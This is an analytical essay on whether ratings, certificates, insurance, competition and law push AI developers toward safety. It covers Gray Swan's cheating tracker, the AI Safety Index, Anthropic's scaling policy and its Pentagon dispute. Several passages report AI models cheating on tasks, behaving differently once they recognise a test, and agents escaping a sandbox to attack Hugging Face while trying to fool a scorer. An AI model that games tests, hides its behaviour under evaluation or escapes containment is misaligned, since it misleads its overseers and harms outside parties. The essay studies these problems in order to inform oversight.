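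*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, proposes a stricter rule for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Such evaluators should do no other significant business with frontier AI companies and should never accept payment that depends on what they find. Gray Swan tests from outside, so the letter doesn't strictly apply to it, and whether it would qualify depends on how much it earns from developers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts across the field about evaluators' independence and the science of evaluation, as OpenAI and Anthropic expand their work with evaluators.

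### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers grade each area on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The overall score is close to the unweighted average of the six area grades.

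| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Overall letter grades exaggerate some of the differences between companies. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. The numerical scores and the grades for separate areas are more informative. No company did better than D+ on existential safety, which concerns preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI, while Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing.

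The index is useful for judging a company's management, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Google DeepMind's C covers both the Gemini model that cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs and the one that cheated in 62.8%. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more, which helps outsiders check its work but doesn't by itself make a model safer.

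The Future of Life Institute has an interest in giving low grades because they help its campaign for AI laws. It began the multimillion-dollar campaign in early 2026, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in a Los Angeles Times interview carried by Magzter that the lack of regulation puts AI companies "in a race to the bottom". Some of the grading also involves political judgment. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm, but a defence ministry choosing a supplier might well disagree.

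The first index, in 2024, gave most companies Ds and Fs. Tegmark has answered the complaint that the grades are a form of public shaming by saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody" but to give companies a reason to improve. The quotation appears in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that repeats an IEEE Spectrum article.

### Certificates for managing AI

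ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It works much like ISO 27001, in that the company chooses the scope and pays the assessor, but it has its own list of 38 reference controls. The company also has to write an AI policy and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, including people who aren't its customers.

The auditor checks how a company finds and handles risks but doesn't run a standard test on the model. Two companies with equally good procedures could accept very different levels of risk and receive the same certificate. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Anthropic all have the certificate, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them. It does cover some of what SOC 2's old criteria miss about AI, and, like a SOC 2 report, it may push a company without procedures to write some.

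AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It covers a particular AI agent, such as one that answers customers' calls, and its requirements include data protection, security, safety and reliability. An auditor examines the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent answers or misuse its tools. They repeat the tests at least every three months, which suits AI much better than an annual check. The result is still pass or fail. The agent's seller usually gets the underlying model from a larger developer, so buyers learn little from the certificate about how that developer built or trained the model.

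### What insurance adds

Certificates usually work only if buyers care about them, but insurance could reward careful suppliers even if their customers never asked about safety. Suppose a careless agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, and a careful one has a 2% chance. An insurer would expect to pay out $50,000 a year for the careless agent and $20,000 for the careful one. If a certificate let the insurer tell them apart, it could charge the careful supplier about $30,000 a year less, so the certificate would pay for itself if it cost less than that. American car insurers fund crash tests for a similar reason.

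For this to work, the insurer must be able to tell careful suppliers from careless ones, which is difficult without years of claims data, and the firm that sets the standard must lose something if the standard is too lenient. An insurer that pays the claims wants a strict standard, but a firm that earns mainly from fees and commissions wants more customers, as did the assessors who depended on audit-software companies for referrals.

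Insurance can also give suppliers a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, because it can cover those people's claims. But this works only for harm that a court would make the supplier pay for, and only up to the policy's limit. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The average annual harm is $1 million. If the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer's average annual loss is $1,000, so removing the risk entirely would barely lower the premium. Insurance is therefore likely to do more to stop chatbots from inventing refund policies than to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons.

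### A new model every few days

A carmaker redesigns a model about every five years, and a Euro NCAP rating lasts for six. AI models can be replaced much faster. The newest reports on Gray Swan's tracker, dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, cover five models from two developers. If a company spends three months choosing a model, the supplier may have replaced it by the time the company signs the contract. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, but the next replacement could be worse.

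To keep its results current, Gray Swan tests each new release, which is much easier than buying and crash-testing a car. AIUC-1 repeats its tests every quarter. The results may still not apply if a supplier updates the model without changing its name, or if a buyer gives the same model new tools.

If a rating did persuade AI developers to make their models safer, the improvement would reach users faster than improvements in car safety do. A safer car protects people only as drivers buy it, which takes many years, while a developer can move all its online customers to a safer model within weeks. Developers can't do this with open-weight models, which customers run themselves.

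### When capability passes for safety

A more capable AI model may get a better safety score without being any safer in the intended sense, whereas a more powerful engine doesn't earn a car a better crash rating. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *Safetywashing*, using the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests, such as reasoning and general knowledge, into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score across dozens of models.

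Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. For example, a model with wider knowledge does better on questions about popular misconceptions, even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. Other measures, such as some tests of bias, had little to do with capability. The risk of misuse could get worse as capability rose, since a more capable model knows more about weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report each benchmark's correlation with capability and concentrate on measures that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

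Capability explains cheating less well. The AI Security Institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable the model is. Consistent with this, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more often in the institute's tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Gray Swan's cheating score therefore probably measures something that developers can improve separately from capability.

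Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. In Kouremetis's study, models that had no instructions against cheating passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who relied on pass rates would have paid for ability the models didn't have, so customers have a selfish reason to want a score for cheating. They don't have that reason to want a score on biological weapons.

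### Products that recognise the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. The fraud came to light in 2015 after researchers measured exhaust fumes in ordinary driving.

An AI model may also behave differently in a test without its developer intending it, because the model can notice that a scenario looks artificial and change what it does. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding a line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1,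 whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They still suggest that a low cheating score could partly reflect a model's skill at recognising tests, which would be another way for capability to be mistaken for safety.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

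Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better, however. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning or a restriction and must decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning because that appears to be what the testers want.

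This may explain part of peralice's result, since the added line hinted to Fable 5.2 both that it was being tested and why. It also makes the comparison with Volkswagen imperfect, because Volkswagen's test results were always too good, while an AI model's could be too good or too bad. A buyer can't tell from the score which way it is off.

Measuring cars on the road revealed Volkswagen's true emissions, and OpenAI says it has started to track the gap between its tests and real use. But only the developer and its customers have records of real use, so an independent tester would need access to them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, partly because risk depends on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. The heads of several AI companies have agreed to this in principle.

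Testing only finished products would also have missed one of 2026's most serious incidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually look. Apollo wants to be hired for this kind of work, but its point about the timing is sound. A model harmed Hugging Face before any buyer could have consulted a rating of it.

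### Has a grade changed anything?

There is no public evidence that any of the four schemes has changed what a customer bought. This is unsurprising for the tracker, which had been public for only a few days by early December 2026. Kolter hopes it will start a race to the top, and says that companies running open-weight models themselves need to know how well those models behave by default. The public ranking can't have caused the big improvements between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4, and between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, because they came before it. Developers already had a reason to reduce cheating, since it annoys their customers.

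The index has had more time to take effect, but the results are discouraging. Of the eight companies it graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, one improved, four got worse and three kept the same grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, all four of the top-ranked companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Their grades might have fallen further without the index, but there is no sign that customers punished them.

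The best evidence on whether outside testing changes products comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or companies. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems quietly or without giving credit, so the share of findings they ignored is probably lower. The other 25 findings show that outside testing can change a product, but not that competition for customers was the reason.

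AI has no equivalent of road-death statistics. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, and rates 121 of them as severe and 618 as significant. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories. The collection also doesn't include the number of agents in use, so a rise in reports could mean that agents had become more dangerous or just more common.

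## Anthropic's attempt to compete on safety

Gray Swan has only just begun trying to start a race to the top, but Anthropic has been trying since 2021, when a group of former OpenAI researchers founded it. They wanted to show that a developer could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and they expected rivals to copy Anthropic's precautions. Anthropic now has strong models, plenty of money and a reputation for safety, so if the plan works, the effects should be visible in how its rivals behave.

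### Recruits more than customers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". In the second part of the essay, from November 30, he explained that he expected other companies to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published and to match any responsible practices that attracted the best staff. He also expected detailed public analyses of risk to help society oversee the industry. He stressed that he didn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

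Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He mentions customers only once: "Sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers, or for media."

This argument is better than the popular version, in which customers push companies to be safer. Buyers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people. A researcher choosing between job offers may care about those people, and probably understands the danger better than a purchasing department. Good AI researchers are also scarce, so companies have to listen to them.

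But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and his account doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. Job applicants, like buyers, can reward only what they can see from outside the company. Hiring may also change where people work without changing how companies behave. If the most careful researchers all join Anthropic, its rivals lose the employees most likely to argue for caution.

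Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Some critics think Anthropic's founders had already sped up the field before they started the company. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the success of those models encouraged other companies to build their own. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that moral concern and self-interest can't be aligned in this way. He notes, for example, that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

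In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described Anthropic and OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment". The result is hard to interpret, because the two companies would look alike both if OpenAI followed Anthropic's example and if Anthropic had made no difference.

### Who copied whom

Anthropic's best evidence that rivals copy it is the spread of frontier safety policies, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Anthropic believes its policy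 pushed OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of a company announcement.

The order of events fits that claim, but governments were active at the same time.

| Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven American AI companies make voluntary safety promises | The White House announces the promises |
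| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | Britain asks leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish such policies by the next summit |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its policy | The next summit opens in Paris a week later |

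In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic released its policy, OpenAI announced that it was writing one too. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but the British government had already asked for such policies, and OpenAI's staff had worried about the same dangers for years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was also promoting such policies and had advised Anthropic on its policy.

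Google DeepMind and Meta published just before summits, which suggests the deadlines mattered to them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, points out that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic, which is slow for a race.

Anthropic probably supplied the template for other companies' safety policies, and governments probably set the deadlines. Neither explanation involves pressure from customers. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and few of them would have had to invent much.

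The template then reached companies through the law as well. Williams and Freund say that these policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules on AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic's example may have had its largest effect by showing legislators that such policies were practical. Amodei can fairly count this effect as part of his plan, which always included better public oversight, but it doesn't require companies to compete.

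### What the policies promise

All three companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model passes a threshold. Their promises differ in how firm they are and in what happens if a rival is less careful. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns below describe the 2025 versions of their policies.

| | Anthropic, until February 2026 | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
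|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or release a dangerous model until safeguards make the risk acceptable | To keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish regular reports on risk | Sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with "high" capability, and during development for "critical" capability | To review the case that a model is safe before releasing it, once it reaches a critical level |
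| If rivals are less careful | From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards | Anthropic makes most stronger safeguards depend on what rivals do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, but must say so publicly | Google DeepMind notes that some measures protect society only if others adopt them too |

Each AI company decides for itself whether its model has passed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, whereas a start-up seeking a SOC 2 report has to persuade an outside auditor. Anthropic has a third party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the results were safe.

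Still, the policies have changed products. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on the protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, stresses how much effort the protections took. In July, OpenAI released an agent under its own stronger safeguards for biology. Hardly any customers had asked for either, and the filters sometimes interfere with legitimate work. Something other than customer demand must therefore explain the spending, such as the companies' own fears, their staff, or the expectation of laws.

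The two-month gap shows that safeguards against misuse can spread through an industry whose customers don't ask for them. OpenAI wasn't necessarily copying, though, since both companies' models were becoming capable of giving more dangerous help at about the same time.

Escape clauses can also spread from one company's policy to another's. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the October 2024 version widened this to cover any rival that was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its own clause about rivals six months later. That may be a coincidence, but a company that looks to competitors for standards will also see their exceptions.

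### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, issued on February 24, 2026, removed language implying that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change mainly weakened its promises about future models. For example, it had committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a very capable model. It now recommends that level of security for the whole industry but says it can't commit to meeting it alone.

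Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose Anthropic has 40% of the market and its rivals have 60%, and that each point of market share carries 1 unit of risk at Anthropic and 3 at its rivals. The total risk is 40 × 1 + 60 × 3, or 220. If Anthropic pauses and all its customers move to rivals, the risk rises to 100 × 3, or 300. If only a quarter of them move and the rest stop using AI, it falls to 70 × 3, or 210. In this example, pausing reduces the risk as long as fewer than a third of Anthropic's customers switch to a rival.

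So the argument depends on how many customers would switch and on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals. If it were no safer, pausing could only reduce the risk. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The example also leaves out two benefits of pausing. A pause could slow rivals who follow Anthropic's lead, and it would show governments that a leading developer thinks the danger is serious.

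Williams and Freund give a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also cite Karnofsky's view that no one can currently achieve the highest grade of security.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has cut a significant amount of information from the public version. Otherwise, Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

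In an appendix on competitors, the new policy also commits Anthropic to delaying an extremely capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, but only while it thinks it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its close rivals can show strong safety measures and it can't yet match them. But neither promise would apply if Anthropic and two rivals were nearly level and one of the rivals was careless, which is when a race to the bottom is most likely. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its rivals wouldn't all have strong safety measures.

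Anthropic's third promise, which covers ordinary competition, is to make a serious effort to match any clearly better safeguard a rival adopts if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and urge others to promise the same. The commitment is modest because it excludes any safeguard that would cost Anthropic more than it cost the rival.

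Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or explain away. But they noted that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding, despite the escape clause, and that some had lost trust in the company. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

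That may have happened, since by the summer the AI Safety Index's reviewers had found a retreat from pause commitments. But OpenAI had its escape clause before February, so Anthropic's revision can't be the only cause.

Max Tegmark, whose institute publishes the index, was harsher. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". He blamed the companies for the race, saying they had spent years stalling regulation that could have restrained all of them at once. Anthropic has kept editing the policy since, and had reached version 3.4 by July.

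The old promise was easy to make in 2023, when no model was near the higher thresholds. It was a weak signal by Spence's test, because careless and careful companies can both easily make a promise that they can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep. The ASL-3 safeguards were a better signal because Anthropic had to build them.

### Faults that customers notice

Steven Adler argues that competition does fix some faults, because customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy. In April 2025, users complained after an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company was "working on fixes asap, some today", and it withdrew the update within days. Adler adds that when one company solves such a problem, the others have to find a solution quickly.

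He objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. He calls this the adoption problem. Every relevant developer has to adopt good enough practices, and competition may not get the last few to do so. He wants laws to "lift up the floor" as well. He also credits Anthropic for not claiming that a race to the top would be enough, though he thinks media coverage has sometimes suggested it.

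The safety of the least careful developer matters most for catastrophes, which one developer could cause on its own. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth developer has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 5.9%. If a race to the top cut the nine careful developers' risk to zero but left the tenth unchanged, the total would fall only to 5%. If it instead brought the tenth level with the other nine, the total would fall to about 1%.

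Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more hopeful. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. His evidence is Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri uses one AI model to hold long, realistic conversations with the model being tested and try to draw out faults such as deception, flattery or sabotage. Another model then scores the conversations.

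OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all improved their Petri scores considerably during 2025. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, welcomed "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number that engineers can try to improve step by step. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies find safety by trial and correction because they can't know in advance what will work. On that view, halting development would also halt the learning that makes AI safer.

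The improvement may well be real, but Rinehart doesn't show that competition caused it. xAI faced the same competition, and he calls its results "a different story altogether". xAI's Grok 4.7 later cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. Optimising for a test can also mislead engineers, much as IIHS's driver-side test led carmakers to strengthen only that side of the car. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Rinehart himself says there is no guarantee that the trend will hold as models become much more capable.

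His article appeared in April 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A lower average score on an audit does not rule out a few very bad failures.

Adler and Rinehart disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect companies to work on deception and flattery, which annoy customers. Adler's argument is about harm that customers wouldn't notice and companies that lag behind. Petri's scores can't show whether a developer guards its model against theft, or whether it would hold back a profitable model that it thought was dangerous.

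### A customer that wanted fewer limits

In the winter of 2026, the US Defense Department, a large customer of Anthropic, objected to one of the company's safety measures. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic didn't change its position, the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems.

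A few hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. It says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics told Axios that its agreement left broad room for military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

The public reacted differently. Within days, Claude rose to the top of the download charts in Apple's App Store, which Axios took as a sign that choosing competitive power over safety may not win over consumers. The rise is weak evidence of what consumers prefer, because the app is free to download, chart positions drop when interest fades, and the dispute had put Anthropic in the news. Still, it shows that some people will act on a company's stand over harm to others when they hear about it and acting is free.

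Anthropic's share of Ramp's business customers also kept growing that spring. The Pentagon's label evidently didn't ruin the company, but nobody has measured how much business it gained or lost as a result.

Anthropic went to court and got conflicting rulings. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic applied for a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

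The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Pentagon's concern is understandable, since a commander doesn't want a private company to be able to change or restrict a tool in the middle of an operation. But the same control lets a developer correct a model that misbehaves or cut off someone who misuses it, so a feature that makes AI safer for the public can make it less secure for the buyer.

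The government can also fairly argue that it should decide how the armed forces use a weapon, because elected officials and courts, unlike Anthropic's managers, answer to the public for that use. But a company doesn't have to sell its product for every legal purpose, and the department could have bought from someone else without labelling Anthropic a risk.

Ratings and certificates would not have helped here, because the Pentagon knew exactly which restrictions came with Claude. It preferred the product without them, and its reaction went beyond paying less. The people the restrictions would have protected, such as Americans under surveillance, were not part of the purchase.

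The dispute also shows how quickly a rival can undo one company's restraint. Anthropic could refuse to take part in surveillance, but it couldn't stop a competitor from supplying a model for it. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, the department would have had to accept them or do without the best models. But an agreement among developers to refuse a customer may violate competition law, and each company would gain by breaking it.

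Refusing made Anthropic's claims more believable, because Anthropic gave up a customer that a company without those principles would have kept. A cynical company might also have refused if it had expected the publicity to be worth more than the contract, but that would have been an odd gamble given how much power the government has over an AI developer.

### Asking for a law

Amodei had asked for regulation before, including in testimony to the US Senate in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His September essay went further and called for companies to slow down. He argued that AI was now helping to build its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the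 internet.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of his plan, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. On September 29, they signed an accord at the White House that recommended similar steps.

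Rivals matched this promise much faster than the 17 months Meta took, but their response was still mostly a promise. Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and Anthropic's evaluators have no similar enforcement power behind them.

Then a leak made Anthropic's lobbying look less ambitious than its essays. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological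 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI.

The draft allowed developers to pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Suppliers pay their SOC 2 auditors in much the same way, which caused problems because the auditors wanted to be hired again.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. This is plausible, since the government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a law with a high threshold might rule out such improvised measures. Hashim also feared that a weak law would prevent a stronger one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described safety campaigners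 as "viscerally angry". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded developer, was now on the defensive.

Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said its policies were sensible and matched what the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, it agreed to revise the bill. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it, so outsiders have good reason to read the bills as well as the company's essays.

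The November essay outlined a stronger law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and give the government power over the pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could block training or releases, and that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote.

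On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on AI far more intelligent than people. They wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. That week Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation".

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies making many small models can't. That would be a serious problem if the rules covered every model. But Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, though safety campaigners answer that small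 models anyone can download also have risks.

Binding rules now look more likely than they did in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Unlike Anthropic's draft, none of the three would override stronger state laws. One would require approval before each release of an advanced model. But Stanton reported that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so a bill might pass Congress and still not become law.

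Amodei's appeal concedes, on the most important point, that competition isn't enough. He still calls the race to the top "a powerful way to counteract" the race to the bottom, but he no longer expects it to bring every developer into line, which is what Adler said competition couldn't do. Anthropic had already conceded most of this in its February policy, where it wrote that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers.

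Anthropic's support for legislation is consistent with its attempt to compete on safety, because it never presented competition as a substitute for law. Its example may also have made the proposed law more realistic, because legislators can point to safety policies and risk reports that companies already produce, and to evaluators who have started work.

Anthropic's self-imposed delays give a rough idea of how much one company can slow down alone under competition. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which is weak evidence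 that investors weren't alarmed.

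## American and Chinese AI in foreign markets

The kind of law Amodei wants would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, whose models compete with American AI in most of the world and are often cheaper. American officials expect foreign buyers to prefer AI from a country they trust. If they're right, customers abroad could pressure careless developers that Congress can't reach.

### What America offers

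In July 2025, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program with the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). He wanted other countries to adopt American AI and standards, and to depend less on technology from America's adversaries. Groups of companies propose packages with five layers: chips and data centres, systems for preparing data, AI models, security for those models, and applications in fields such as healthcare or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk.

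Every package therefore has to include security, and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires applicants to describe their privacy and security measures. Applicants must also name the American cybersecurity standards those measures meet, or comparable standards that suit the target country. The agency's examples are the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and NIST's lists of security controls, which are also the basis for FedRAMP's requirements. These cover matters such as access, encryption and recovery from attacks. Under the call, applicants don't have to show that their AI model resists misuse or have it independently tested.

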